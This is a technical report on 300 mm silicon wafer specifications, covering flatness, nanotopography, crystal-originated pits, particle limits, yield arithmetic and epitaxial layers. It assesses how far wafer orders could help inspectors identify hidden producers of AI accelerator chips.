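Clamping also turns errors in shape into errors of position. Freiberger, a German wafer maker, defines warp by the distance of an unclamped wafer's middle surface from a reference plane. When a clamp flattens a warped wafer, the front surface stretches in some places and shrinks in others. For a thin plate, a point on the surface moves sideways by about half the thickness times the local slope. If half the thickness is 387 micrometres, a slope of 100 nm over 10 mm moves the point by 387 micrometres × 0.00001, or about 4 nm. Chipmakers call misalignment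 between layers overlay error, and leading-edge chips allow only a few nanometres of it (an estimate).

However, much of this movement cancels out. If the wafer has the same shape at every exposure, each layer shifts by the same amount and the layers still line up. The scanner can also correct smooth distortions, such as a uniform expansion. Overlay errors come mainly from changes in shape between exposures, which arise inside the fab. For example, a deposited film may pull on the wafer, or one layer may go through an immersion scanner, which holds the wafer by suction, and the next through an EUV machine. A low limit on warp helps, but it would be weak evidence about the product, because memory makers also deposit thick films and need tight overlay.

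### Forecasts, patents and catalogue values

There is no public list of the flatness limits that fabs now use. The best-known forecast comes from the 2006 International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). *Manufacture and Metrology of 300 mm Silicon Wafers with Ultra-Low Thickness Variations* (Griesmann, Wang and colleagues, 2007) summarised that forecast, which said the allowable site flatness for 300 mm wafers would be below 45 nm by 2010 and might be as low as 25 nm by 2015. The 2007 edition of the ITRS kept both values and extended the forecast to 11 nm in 2022.

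These limits are less scientific than they look. In almost every year of the 2007 table, the flatness limit equals the DRAM half-pitch, the distance that then defined a memory generation. The committee tightened the limit in step with circuit dimensions, although depth of focus does not shrink at the same rate. Its forecast for 2022 was about a quarter of the 42 nm that the illustrative budget allows for standard EUV. By 2011 the committee suspected that it had overstated how flat wafers needed to be, and it wanted to know more about what new transistor structures would require before modelling the trend further.

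The 2007 forecast also gives the same flatness limit for DRAM and high-performance logic, so an inspector who took it literally could not use flatness to tell the two apart.

Chipmakers' flatness limits varied more than a single forecast suggests. Huff and colleagues reported that the limits in a survey fell into two groups. In one, the limit in nanometres was about equal to the number in the technology generation's name, and in the other it was about 40% looser. For a 45-nanometre process, one buyer might have asked for 45 nm and another for 63 nm. If that split persists, the flatness limit on an order may reflect a company's usual practice as much as the product it makes.

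The table lists the forecasts alongside other kinds of figures. Siltronic owns the patent by Wenski, Altmann and colleagues. The values from Okmetic, a Finnish wafer supplier, are for test wafers. *Semiconductor wafer having epitaxial layer* (2022) is another US patent on wafers with flat edges.

| Source | Wafer | Measure | Value | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenski, Altmann and colleagues (2005), in *Epitaxially coated semiconductor wafer and process for producing it* | Epitaxial | SFQR | 130 nm or less | Patent claim |
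| Okmetic's *300 mm test and monitor silicon wafers* | "Super flat" test wafer for lithography | SFQR | 100 nm or less | Supplier's catalogue value |
| ITRS, 2007 edition | DRAM and logic | SFQR | 65 nm in 2007, 45 nm in 2010, 25 nm in 2015, 11 nm in 2022 | Roadmap forecast |
| Hu and colleagues | Polished | ESFQR | About 30 to 70, average 50 (presumably nm) | Measurement |
| *Semiconductor wafer having epitaxial layer* | Epitaxial | ESFQR | 10 nm or less | Patent claim |
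| *Flat epitaxial wafer having minimal thickness variation* | Epitaxial, for the newest logic transistors | ESFQR | 11.3 nm or less | Patent claim |

Okmetic's page gives its limits in millimetres, but the unit must be micrometres, since 0.10 mm would be an eighth of the wafer's thickness. A wafer sold as "super flat" for checking lithography machines therefore has a looser flatness limit than the 2007 forecast for production wafers. A wafer's marketing name doesn't show whether it suits leading-edge chips.

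An undated National Taiwan University seminar notice, written while Intel and TSMC had 10-nanometre processes in pilot production, describes wafers for leading-edge logic with less than 20 nm of height variation within a chip and less than 200 nm across the whole wafer. The notice does not name the standard measures, so these figures are best treated as estimates, but they suggest that wafers in practice had to be much flatter than focus alone required.

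The widest gap is in edge flatness. According to the 2022 patent, an epitaxial layer grows at different rates on the differently angled crystal faces at the rim, which makes the edge uneven. The inventors covered the edge and back of the wafer with oxide before growing the layer, so that silicon grew almost only on the front. The resulting wafer had an ESFQR of 8 nm and an average ZDD of −27 nm/mm², compared with 23 nm and −120 nm/mm² for a wafer without the oxide.

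The 2026 patent uses a thinner layer instead. On one common crystal orientation, the worst edge sector measured 10 nm with layers of 0.3 or 0.5 micrometres, 11 nm with 1 micrometre and 18 nm with 2 micrometres. The wafer is meant for gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel. Chipmakers are adopting this design in the most advanced logic.

Hu and colleagues' wafers had ESFQR values several times as high as those in the two patents, but the measurements differed. Hu and colleagues excluded the outer 2 mm of the wafer, while both patents exclude 1 mm. The wider exclusion hides some of the worst roll-off, so it probably makes the gap look smaller than it is. Their sectors were also longer, at 35 mm against 30 mm in the 2022 patent and 15 mm in the 2026 patent, which makes the gap look larger. If leading-edge fabs require edges like those in the patents while legacy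 fabs accept ordinary ones, ESFQR would distinguish the two better than SFQR does. But a patent shows what a supplier can make and wants to protect, and customers' limits may be looser.

The evidence for other chips is thinner, so the flatness limits given for them here are estimates. There is no public limit specific to 3D NAND, a flash memory that stacks its cells in many layers. Because makers gain capacity by adding layers, most patterns in 3D NAND can be coarser than in advanced DRAM, and the focus requirement is probably looser too. A legacy process probably keeps the limit set when it was new, which would be around 45 nm for a process introduced in 2010 if the fab followed the roadmap.

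Legacy wafers may also be flatter than their buyers need. According to the ITRS, 300 mm wafers became much flatter when suppliers began polishing both sides at once, and the committee expected small improvements to that method to suffice until about the 20-nanometre generation. A supplier that polishes every 300 mm wafer this way has no reason to make the ones for car chips less flat. Some makers of 200 mm wafers also needed double-sided polishing for chips beyond the 90-nanometre generation.

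Most wafers in a batch are much flatter than the specified limit requires. The roadmap's committee noted that site flatness usually follows a roughly lognormal distribution, with many good wafers and a long tail of poor ones. As an illustration, suppose that the worst site on the median wafer measures 20 nm and that the natural logarithm of this value has a standard deviation of 0.3 across wafers. About 99.7% of the wafers would then meet a 45 nm limit, and 77% would meet a 25 nm limit. A hidden producer could order wafers to the 45 nm limit, measure them and keep the flattest three-quarters. This would waste some silicon, but the order would look like a legacy chipmaker's.

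Makers could also produce extremely flat wafers by 2007, though it was expensive. That year, Griesmann and colleagues reduced the thickness variation across whole 300 mm wafers to about 40 nm. They measured the wafers with infrared light, then corrected them one patch at a time with a small spot of magnetically controlled polishing fluid. The obstacles to flatness are therefore cost and speed, not access to a scarce material.

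Standards are catching up slowly. The title of SEMI's guide to instruments for measuring wafer shape (SEMI M49) goes only as far as the 16-nanometre generation. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Japan TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2025) reported that a revision extending it to 3 nanometres had passed its ballot. By April the task force still had a comment on the revision to discuss, according to SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Japan TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2026). Because the guide covers measuring instruments, even the new version will not specify how flat a 3-nanometre wafer has to be, but it could help an inspectorate choose equipment for checking whether sample wafers match an order.

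### Nanotopography and polishing

A wafer can pass every flatness test and still have enough nanotopography (shallow ripples in its surface) to spoil a chip.

To measure nanotopography, an instrument maps the unclamped wafer's front surface, and software filters out the long slopes and curves. The software then moves a small circular window over the filtered map and records the height difference between the highest and lowest points inside it. The roadmap uses a window 2 mm across. For a regular ripple with height H and wavelength L, the largest reading from a window of diameter D is H × sin(πD/L), as long as D is less than half of L. In a 2 mm window, a 10 nm ripple that repeats every 5 mm gives a reading of 9.5 nm, but one that repeats every 20 mm gives only 3.1 nm. Because the small window is less sensitive to long ripples, analysts often add a larger one.

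Short ripples matter because of chemical-mechanical polishing, in which a rotating pad and an abrasive liquid level a film on the wafer. The pad follows a slope that extends over several centimetres, but it is too stiff to follow a dip only a few millimetres wide. Polishing therefore leaves the top of the film flatter than the silicon below, so the film is thinner over bumps and thicker over dips.

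In a simple model, the error in film thickness is the height of the ripple times a factor that ranges from 0, for a pad that follows the surface perfectly, to 1, for a pad that bridges every dip. With a factor of 0.7, a 10 nm ripple produces a 7 nm difference in thickness, or 7% of a 100 nm film. That is enough to leave unwanted material in one place and expose the layer beneath in another. Ripples affect polishing most directly in one of the first steps of chipmaking, when the fab fills trenches between transistors with oxide and polishes off the excess, because few other layers lie between the wafer and the pad at that point.

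The 2007 edition of the ITRS set its nanotopography limit at a quarter of the DRAM half-pitch, a rule it called empirical. This gave forecast limits of 16 nm in 2007, 11 nm in 2010, 6 nm in 2015 and 3 nm in 2022. As with flatness, the same limits applied to memory and logic.

Fabs can reduce their sensitivity to ripples by changing the polishing pad, the polishing liquid or the thickness of the film. This may explain why Huff and colleagues found that chipmakers were either very interested in nanotopography or not interested at all. If so, an order that leaves the nanotopography field blank could come from a buyer that makes undemanding chips or from one that has solved the problem through its own polishing. SEMI's guide to measuring nanotopography in volume production covers generations from 130 to 22 nanometres, so it does not cover 7-nanometre-class chips.

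### Bonded wafers and power from the back

Chipmakers also care about wafer shape because it affects bonding. In fusion bonding, a machine brings two very smooth oxide surfaces together, and the attraction between them spreads the contact outwards from where they first touch. Hybrid bonding also joins small copper pads in the two surfaces, making thousands or millions of electrical connections at once.

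Ripples rarely prevent the wafers from bonding, because silicon bends to close the gaps. The maximum height of a gap that can close increases with the square of its width, as long as the gap is wide compared with the wafer's thickness. An estimate based on thin-plate bending suggests that a gap 4 mm across and 100 nm high would close under ordinary bonding forces. Nanotopography of 10 nm is far below that height. The rim is harder to bond, because roll-off on both wafers opens a gap with no silicon beyond it to help pull it shut. The outermost ring may stay unbonded and break away during grinding to thin one of the wafers, so fabs often trim off this ring.

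Copper pads tolerate less height error than oxide and must sit within a few nanometres of the surrounding surface. The fab achieves this by polishing, so wafer ripples affect the pads through the same thickness errors as before. Bending also shifts the pattern sideways, and the shift depends on slope in the same way as on a scanner's clamp. For a 10 nm ripple with a 5 mm wavelength, the steepest slope is about six parts in a million and the resulting shift is about 2.4 nm, which is negligible for copper pads several hundred nanometres apart.

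Nanotopography matters for backside power delivery, a recent change in advanced logic. Conventional chips carry power and signals in wiring on the same side of the transistors. With backside delivery, the fab builds the transistors and signal wiring, bonds the wafer face down to a second wafer that acts as a carrier, and removes nearly all of the original silicon from the back. It then prints the power wiring on the exposed side. Some of these connections must line up with transistor features to within a few nanometres, on a wafer that the bonding has distorted. The scanner can correct a smooth distortion, but has more difficulty with one that changes every few millimetres, which is the scale of nanotopography. Intel uses backside delivery in its 18A process. A fab with such a process has reason to order low nanotopography and tight edge geometry for both the device wafer and the carrier,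 even though the carrier holds no transistors.

These requirements do not form a useful signature of advanced logic, because other chipmakers adopted bonding earlier and on a large scale. Makers of phone cameras bond a wafer of light sensors to a wafer of circuits. Some makers of 3D NAND build the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers, then bond them. In Silicon Semiconductor's *How Materials Will Unlock the Future of Advanced Packaging* (2026), the equipment maker EV Group advertises high-volume bonding machines for image sensors, memory and stacked processors. Wafer suppliers also serve these markets from the same product range. Okmetic's *300 mm Epitaxial (EPI) silicon wafers* lists logic, memory, power, imaging and advanced packaging as uses for one family of wafers.

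Bonding may also spread among logic makers that lack EUV. Silicon Semiconductor describes a Huawei design approach called LogicFolding, which distributes logic vertically to shorten signal paths. If Huawei's manufacturers build the layers on separate wafers and bond them, they will need smooth, well-shaped wafers even for chips printed with immersion scanners. An inspector who saw an unfamiliar buyer order such wafers would then have to consider that they might be for stacked AI processors, though they could just as well be for camera sensors or phone memory chips.

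## Crystal pits, particles and their effect on chip yield

A buyer's limits on surface defects might reveal more about its product than its flatness requirements do, because a defect wastes more silicon when the chip is larger. A pit that ruins a phone processor wastes perhaps 70 mm² of silicon, but the same pit in the logic chip of an AI accelerator can waste 800 mm². Accelerator makers therefore have an unusually strong reason to order wafers with few defects.

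### How voids form in the crystal

Hot silicon contains two kinds of atomic flaw. A vacancy is a missing atom in the lattice, and a self-interstitial is an extra silicon atom squeezed between the regular positions. Both enter the crystal as molten silicon freezes onto the ingot. When they meet, the extra atom fills the empty place and both flaws disappear. Most of these meetings happen within 2 or 3 cm of the melt, at around 1,300 °C, and leave only the kind of flaw that was in surplus.

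In 1982 the physicist Vladimir Voronkov worked out which flaw would be left in surplus. As Válek and Šik explain in *Defect Engineering During Czochralski Crystal Growth and Silicon Wafer Manufacturing*, the result depends on two flows. The rising crystal carries both flaws upwards at its growth rate, v, which favours vacancies because they are slightly more numerous at the melting point. Both flaws also diffuse upwards, towards the region where they cancel each other out. This second flow grows with G, the rate at which temperature falls with height, and favours self-interstitials (spare silicon atoms) because they move faster. The surplus therefore depends on the ratio v/G. The crystal has spare vacancies above a critical value of about 0.13 mm² per minute per kelvin, and spare silicon atoms below it.

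Suppose the temperature just above the melt falls by 3 K per millimetre at the centre of the crystal and by 4 K per millimetre at the edge, which loses heat faster. (These gradients are made up.) The critical growth rate is then 0.13 × 3 = 0.39 mm a minute at the centre and 0.52 at the edge. At 0.6 mm a minute the whole crystal has excess vacancies, and at 0.3 it has excess silicon atoms. At 0.45 the centre has excess vacancies and the edge has excess atoms. No single speed suits both places, so a maker that wants to avoid both flaws must first redesign the furnace to even out the gradient, then hold the speed steady and very close to the critical value. *Relating Microdefects to Growth Conditions*, which combines models of heat flow and point defects, finds that the v/G rule breaks down when the pulling speed varies strongly.

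As the crystal cools, the lattice can hold fewer vacancies. At roughly 1,100 °C the surplus starts to gather into voids, which are usually eight-sided with a thin lining of oxide. Válek and Šik say the voids are typically about 100 nm in size, with a density of a million per cubic centimetre. Spare silicon atoms gather into dislocation loops instead, which range from about one to tens of micrometres across and do more harm, so wafer makers have usually pulled crystals fast enough to keep vacancies in excess and have tolerated the voids. In a simulation that Akatsuka, Okui and colleagues compared with experiments, faster pulling made the voids smaller but more numerous (*Calculation of Size Distribution of Void Defect in Czochralski Silicon*).

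Slow, controlled pulling near the critical ratio leaves too few flaws of either kind to form clusters. The crystal is nearly free of voids, but each furnace produces less silicon, and the cost is highest for 300 mm crystals. Suppliers can instead pull the crystal quickly with a little nitrogen, which keeps the voids small, and then anneal the wafers at about 1,200 °C. Annealing dissolves voids in the top 10 micrometres or so, which is deep enough for most chips. An epitaxial layer also solves the problem by covering the pits with new silicon.

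### Counting pits and particles

A crystal-originated pit (COP) is the opening left where the finished surface of a wafer cuts through a void. In an untreated wafer from a fast-pulled crystal, voids 100 nm across, at a density of a million per cubic centimetre, would leave an estimated 10 pits on each square centimetre of surface, or about 7,000 on a 300 mm wafer.

Engineers originally called these pits crystal-originated particles, and many still do. The 2011 edition of the ITRS traces the name to the automated particle scanners that first detected them. Cleaning removes real particles, but the usual cleaning liquid slowly etches silicon and enlarges the pits. Válek and Šik note that ordinary laser counters could detect the pits after repeated cleaning.

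A scanner sweeps a laser spot across the wafer. Clean, polished silicon reflects nearly all the light in one direction, while a particle or pit scatters some of it into detectors at other angles. The industry calls anything that scatters light this way a localised light scatterer (LLS). According to SEMI's *Guide for Developing Specifications for Silicon Wafer Surface Features*, newer scanners can report pits and particles separately.

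A scanner reports a defect's size based on how much light the defect scatters. Engineers calibrate the machine with spheres of known size, so a "65 nm" defect is one that scatters as much light as a 65 nm sphere. SEMI's *Practice for Calibrating Scanning Surface Inspection Systems* describes wafers carrying these spheres as references for light intensity rather than size standards. For spheres much smaller than the wavelength of the light, the amount scattered varies with the sixth power of the diameter, so a 30 nm sphere scatters about a hundredth as much light as a 65 nm sphere. Every scanner has a size below which it cannot distinguish defects from background noise.

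A defect count therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the smallest size counted. SVMI (2021), a Californian wafer supplier, lists a 300 mm wafer with at most 50 particles or pits of 120 nm or larger. A wafer could have thousands of pits that scatter light like 100 nm spheres and still meet that limit. Okmetic allows 30 defects on some of its test wafers at a threshold of 65 nm, but 90 at 30 nm.

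A particle limit can mislead when it is quoted without its size threshold, the smallest particle size counted. The 2007 edition of the ITRS forecast that the limit would rise from 0.15 particles per square centimetre in 2011 to 0.32 in 2012, while the threshold would fall from 65 to 45 nm. The committee assumed that the number of particles above a given size varies with the inverse square of that size, so the two limits are almost equally strict.

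The next table uses the inverse-square rule to convert several limits to a common threshold of 65 nm. The results are rough estimates, and the rule works better for particles than for pits, because pits tend to be similar in size.

| Source | Wafer | Smallest size counted (nm) | Limit per 300 mm wafer | Rough equivalent at 65 nm | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Okmetic | Dummy wafer for conditioning machines | 200 | 50 | 470 | Supplier's catalogue value |
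| SVMI | Polished, boron-doped | 120 | 50 | 170 | Supplier's catalogue value |
| Okmetic | Test wafers for lithography and implantation | 65 | 30 | 30 | Supplier's catalogue value |
| Okmetic | The same test wafers | 30 | 90 | 19 | Supplier's catalogue value |
| ITRS, 2007 edition | DRAM and logic in 2007 | 65 | 218 | 218 | Roadmap forecast |
| ITRS, 2007 edition | DRAM and logic in 2015 | 32 | About 215 | 52 | Roadmap forecast, scaled from 450 mm wafers |
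| ITRS, 2007 edition | DRAM and logic in 2022 | 16 | About 110 | 7 | Roadmap forecast, scaled from 450 mm wafers |

Like its flatness limits, the roadmap's particle limits are the same for DRAM and logic, so they could help an inspector tell old manufacturing processes from new ones, but not processor production from memory production.

The size threshold on a wafer order may be a better clue to the buyer's process generation than the permitted count. KLA's *Defect Inspection and Review*, a catalogue page from a leading maker of scanners, lists one bare-wafer scanner for processes between 10 and 19 nanometres and another for processes from the 40-nanometre range up to half a micrometre. Records of the limits should also be easy to find, because customers specify the number and size of light scatterers and suppliers usually include them in certificates of compliance, according to SEMI's *Guide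 for Specifying Scanning Surface Inspection Systems for Silicon Wafers*. That guide extends to the 5-nanometre generation, further than the wafer guides in SEMI M1, but it covers scanner capabilities and doesn't set limits for wafers.

Even the best scanners cannot detect every particle that can ruin a chip. IRDS's *Yield Enhancement* (2024), a chapter of the roadmap that succeeded the ITRS, puts the smallest such particles at about 3 nm and states that no instrument can reliably monitor them. Its target for the ultrapure water that rinses wafers is fewer than five particles of 7 to 10 nm per wafer. This target covers contamination inside the fab, so it would not appear on a wafer order. Buyers can enforce limits only on defects that a scanner can detect, which probably makes the orders of different advanced chipmakers more alike.

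### What a defect costs

If fatal defects land at random with an average density of D, a chip of area A receives A × D of them on average. The chance that it receives none is

Y = exp(−AD)

where Y is the yield, the fraction of chips that work. Ten fatal defects on a 300 mm wafer, which has an area of 70,686 mm², give a density of 0.000141 per mm². An 800 mm² chip then has a yield of exp(−0.113), or 89%, and a 70 mm² chip has a yield of exp(−0.0099), or 99%. The large chip loses about 11% and the small one about 1%.

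Counting chips gives the same result. A wafer holds roughly 65 of the large chips, and ten defects ruin about seven of them, since some defects land on the same chip or on unused silicon near the edge. The same wafer holds about 930 of the small chips, and ten defects ruin nine of them.

The 2007 roadmap used this formula to set limits for large flaws in epitaxial layers, allowing each wafer property to ruin no more than 1% of chips. For 2007 it assumed a DRAM chip of 93 mm² and a processor of 310 mm². This gave limits of 0.011 defects per square centimetre for DRAM and 0.003 for processors, or about eight and two defects per 300 mm wafer. The same rule would allow ten defects per wafer for 70 mm² phone chips but fewer than one for 800 mm² accelerator chips. On this reasoning, an order for exceptionally clean wafers would suggest that the buyer planned to make very large chips.

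All of these figures assume that every defect is fatal, but many defects do no harm. The roadmap assumed that large flaws in an epitaxial layer had a 100% chance of causing failure and small ones 50%. The particle limits in its tables imply a much lower risk. A particle that lands on a 310 mm² processor has about a 1 in 100 chance of ruining it, because transistors cover only a tenth of the chip and only about one in ten particles that land on them is fatal. With 218 particles on the wafer, an 800 mm² chip would lose 2 to 3% of its yield and a 70 mm² chip about 0.2%. These losses are much lower than if every particle were fatal, but the large chip still loses about 11 times as much as the small one.

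Spare circuits narrow that gap. An accelerator's logic chip consists largely of identical processing blocks, and its maker can switch off a faulty one. Nvidia's H100, for instance, has 144 such blocks, of which the main version uses 132. If blocks with enough spares make up 80% of an 800 mm² chip, a single defect can ruin the chip only by falling in the other 160 mm². Ten fatal defects on the wafer would then ruin 2.2% of the chips instead of 11%, which is only about twice the loss for a phone chip without spares. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the same spares must also cover defects that arise in the fab.

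Memory chips have spare rows and columns of cells, which the maker uses to replace faulty ones found in testing. A defect in the control circuits can still ruin the chip. In HBM, one bad chip can also spoil a whole stack. If each chip in a stack of twelve had an independent 1% chance of failure, 11% of the stacks would fail, the same proportion as for the large logic chip without spares. Makers avoid most of this loss by testing the chips before stacking them.

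The fab's own defects also make the wafer's effect harder to detect. Even a mature leading-edge process might have around 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre (an estimate), or about 70 per wafer, so ten more from the wafer would be a modest increase. A new or secret fab would probably start with many more defects of its own. Whether its owner would accept the extra loss from cheaper wafers is a separate question.

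The formula is an approximation, because real defects often cluster, which leaves more chips intact than random scatter would. The roadmap's committee said in 2011 that validation of such yield models remained elusive after more than forty years of chipmaking.

### What pits do to transistors and memory cells

Experiments on the damage from pits suggest that advanced chips may not always need the cleanest silicon. Much of the early concern was about the gate oxide, the thin insulating layer between a transistor's gate and the silicon below. In tests, oxides grown over pits broke down at lower voltages, but those thinner than about 5 nm did unexpectedly well.

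In *Modelling of Crystal Originated Particles and their impact on Gate Oxide Integrity*, Bearda, Mertens and colleagues investigated how the effect of crystal pits depends on the thickness of the gate oxide. Natural pits vary in shape and position, so the team etched artificial pits and grooves into silicon, grew oxides 4 to 15 nm thick over them and made test capacitors. Capacitors with oxides of 6 nm and thicker leaked heavily. Simulations showed that oxide grows unevenly in a pit and leaves sharp corners, where the electric field concentrates. Below 5 nm this distortion is weaker. Electrons also cross such a thin layer by a different form of tunnelling, which depends less on the local field.

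Leading-edge logic has much thinner gate insulation than this, down to about 2 nm according to the IRDS. The 2011 ITRS no longer included the density of gate-oxide defects as a wafer requirement, because it did not predict yield when the insulation was equivalent to less than 2 nm of oxide. By contrast, legacy chips for cars and chargers often contain transistors that handle 5 volts or more, with gate oxides estimated to be over 10 nm thick. Voids just below the surface can also make power devices leak, according to Válek and Šik. A buyer with a strict limit on pits may therefore be making power chips.

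Memory makers have had other reasons to avoid pits. DRAM stores each bit as a charge that leaks away and must be refreshed regularly. Kim and Wijaranakula (2011), in *Crystallographic Defect Related Degradation in High Density Memory Devices*, linked shorter refresh times and failed bits directly to defects from crystal growth, and found that clusters of vacancies harmed the memory's overall performance. Pits can also let current flow between neighbouring memory transistors through the insulation that separates them. In older DRAM chips, larger pits caused this failure more often, while a thicker nitride film during manufacture made it less likely. The damage from a pit therefore depends on the chipmaker's process as well as on the wafer.

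Pits remain a problem for leading-edge logic because of their size. In TSMC's first 7-nanometre process, the fins (thin upright strips of silicon that form the transistors) are about 30 nm apart, so a pit 100 nm across could damage three of them. Chipmakers do not publish measurements of how many chips they lose this way. Pits also interfere with inspection during manufacture, because scanners may record them as defects that the fab caused. The ITRS, in discussing DRAM, gave this as a reason chipmakers increasingly wanted polished wafers without pits.

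An inspectorate could test sample wafers for harmful pits by making capacitors on them and raising the voltage until the oxide broke down. SEMI has a standard method for this. According to SEMI's *Silicon Wafer NA TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2025), a task force was revising the method and planned a ballot for April 2026. The test would help show whether a supplier had delivered the grade ordered, but several kinds of chipmaker could use the same wafer.

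### Accelerators or advanced chips in general

Low defect density suggests that a wafer is meant for demanding chips, but it is only weak evidence that those chips are accelerators. Under the yield formula, accelerator makers have a stronger reason than phone-chip makers to pay for clean wafers, but they don't necessarily order a separate grade. SMIC, for example, makes both kinds of chip and would probably find it simpler to buy one grade that suits accelerators, which are larger. Suppliers also sell nearly pit-free wafers to many kinds of customer. Okmetic's *300 mm polished silicon wafers* lists wafers without COPs, specified at a threshold of 19 nm, in a range for memory, power, radio, digital and analogue chips. The page also lists interposers and HBM as uses for the range.

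Chip size is not a reliable sign of an accelerator either. A sensor for a full-frame camera measures 36 by 24 mm, or 864 mm², and its maker can use a much older process. Large server processors and network switches also need large areas of silicon with few defects. Some accelerators use several smaller logic chips. AMD's MI300X divides its main arithmetic circuits among eight chips, each roughly 115 mm² by an outside estimate. Ten fatal defects per wafer would ruin 1.6% of those chips, so AMD has less need of exceptionally clean wafers than the accelerator's total size suggests.

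Suppose every hidden AI chip producer, every memory maker and every fab at 7 nanometres and below ordered nearly pit-free wafers, and nobody else did. The memory makers and those fabs account for about 54% of 300 mm production on the 2026 capacity estimates. If they made up a similar share of buyers, such an order would multiply the odds that the buyer was a hidden producer by about 1.9. Orders from makers of power chips and image sensors would reduce that factor.

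## Epitaxial layers and oxygen content

Memory and logic makers may order equally clean and flat wafers, but they usually differ in whether they want an epitaxial layer. In SEMI's February 2026 account of AI demand, logic uses epitaxial wafers and HBM uses polished ones. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* makes almost the same distinction, with polished wafers for memory, epitaxial wafers for highly integrated microprocessors and low-resistance wafers for power devices. If every buyer followed this pattern, inspectors could use it to exclude the memory makers, who account for about 42% of 300 mm capacity.

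The epitaxial layer and the crystal are promising places to look for another reason. According to a history by NIST, the US standards institute, the industry standardised wafer dimensions in the 1970s but not electrical and crystal properties, because these generally depend on the chip process. Oxygen content has no standard value and is among the properties that buyers specify most often.

### Growing the layer

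Epitaxy begins with a finished polished wafer. The supplier places it in a quartz chamber, fills the chamber with hydrogen and uses lamps to heat the wafer to about 1,100 °C. In air, silicon forms a layer of oxide about a nanometre thick, and new silicon deposited on this oxide would not line up with the crystal below. The hot hydrogen removes the oxide in roughly a minute. Some suppliers add hydrogen chloride, which also etches away a little silicon.

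The supplier then lets in a silicon-bearing gas, usually trichlorosilane, which reacts with hydrogen at the wafer's surface:

SiHCl₃ + H₂ → Si + 3HCl

The freed silicon atoms move across the surface until they reach the edge of an unfinished atomic layer, where they settle into the crystal's pattern. A trace of diborane, a gas containing boron, sets the layer's resistivity. At an estimated growth rate of 2 micrometres a minute, a 3-micrometre layer takes 90 seconds. The rate depends mainly on how fast the gas reaches the surface, so the supplier rotates the wafer and adjusts the gas flow to keep the thickness even.

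Once the wafer has cooled, the supplier measures the layer's thickness. If the wafer underneath is heavily doped, infrared light reflects from the boundary between wafer and layer, and interference with the reflection from the top surface gives the thickness. This method doesn't work on a lightly doped wafer, because its optical properties are almost the same as the layer's. The supplier can instead run the same recipe on a heavily doped test wafer and measure that, or weigh the product wafer before and after growing the layer. A 3-micrometre layer adds about half a gram to a 300 mm wafer, which weighs about 128 g.

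To check resistivity, a technician can evaporate metal contacts onto a sample and measure how its capacitance changes with voltage. SEMI has a test method for this, and in December 2025 a working group had just drafted corrections to its formulas. The supplier also measures flatness again, because uneven growth adds to any unevenness in the wafer. In its catalogue, Okmetic lists thickness variation below 0.5% for one of its 300 mm epitaxial wafers. On a 3-micrometre layer that is 15 nm, which would fit within the 36 nm that an immersion scanner might allow for the wafer. For layers up to 120 micrometres thick, used in power devices, Okmetic lists variation below 3%, which could amount to 3,600 nm. A scanner can correct the gradual part of that variation, but nobody would choose such a wafer for fine patterns.

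An order for epitaxial wafers gives more information than an order for polished ones. According to NIST, a 1993 edition of the industry's order form required the buyer to state the conductivity type of both the epitaxial layer and the wafer beneath it, along with the layer's dopant, doping density and thickness. SEMI's *Specification for Silicon Epitaxial Wafers* gives example requirements for integrated circuits and for discrete devices (single components such as power transistors).

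### Lightly and heavily doped wafers

Logic makers have used two main kinds of epitaxial wafer. Both have a top layer lightly doped with boron, which makes the silicon p-type (current flows as if carried by positive charges). In a p/p+ wafer, the silicon under this layer, called the substrate, contains much more boron than the layer does. In a p/p− wafer, the substrate is also lightly doped. GlobalWafers' *Wafer Solutions*, a product guide from a large Taiwanese supplier, gives normal resistivities for wafers used in logic-type circuits that range from about 0.005 ohm-centimetres for heavily doped epitaxial substrates to about 30 ohm-centimetres for polished wafers.

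Chipmakers originally wanted the heavily doped wafer because it prevents latch-up. Logic circuits place n-type and p-type transistors side by side, and the silicon around them forms two more, unwanted transistors. If a surge of current through the silicon creates a voltage of about 0.7 V, one of these turns on and switches on the other. In latch-up, each then keeps the other on, and the pair connects the power supply to ground until someone switches off the chip or it burns out.

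A surge of 10 milliamps through 100 ohms of silicon produces 1 V, which is enough to start latch-up. If heavily doped silicon below the layer reduces the resistance to 5 ohms, the same surge produces only 0.05 V. (These values are illustrative.)

Latch-up is less of a threat in leading-edge logic because it generally needs a supply of 1 V or more to sustain itself, and the main transistors run at around 0.7 V (both figures are estimates). Input and output circuits use higher voltages, but designers can surround them with guard rings, which collect stray current.

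The heavily doped wafer also has a drawback. At high temperature, boron diffuses from it into the epitaxial layer, so the layer has to be thick enough to keep the boron away from the transistors. The 2026 patent on flat wafers for gate-all-around transistors reports tests on layers 0.3 to 2 micrometres thick. The thinnest of these would be poorly suited to a p/p+ wafer, though this is an inference.

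Suppliers' descriptions suggest that advanced logic has moved from p/p+ to p/p− wafers. SUMCO recommended p/p+ wafers, and a version with even more boron, for microprocessors when its customers were moving to 110 and 90 nanometres. Okmetic now recommends p/p− for logic and p/p+ mainly for other products. Shin-Etsu Handotai, a Japanese wafer maker, says a p/p− wafer with nitrogen in its substrate is used worldwide for leading-edge processes. Modern logic therefore most likely uses p/p− wafers, but the evidence is suppliers' marketing rather than a published limit, and individual chipmakers may differ.

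Backside power delivery could revive demand for heavily doped wafers. A fab that removes the silicon behind the transistors has to stop at the right depth. Certain acid mixtures dissolve heavily doped silicon much faster than lightly doped silicon, so etching slows sharply at the lightly doped epitaxial layer of a p/p+ wafer. Image-sensor makers already use this effect. It is unclear how many logic makers will, since a buried film of silicon-germanium can also stop the etching.

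### Why logic makers pay for the layer

The epitaxial layer covers pits in the crystal. Because it grows from gas and not from a melt in a quartz crucible, it starts with almost no oxygen, so oxygen particles cannot form among the transistors and let current leak. The supplier can also control the layer's resistivity more precisely than that of a pulled crystal, whose dopant concentration changes along its length.

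A wafer costs little compared with the value of the large logic chips made on it. SEMI reported worldwide wafer revenue of $11.4 billion in 2025 on shipments of 12,973 million square inches. That averages 88 cents per square inch across all wafer sizes and types, or about $96 for the area of a 300 mm wafer.

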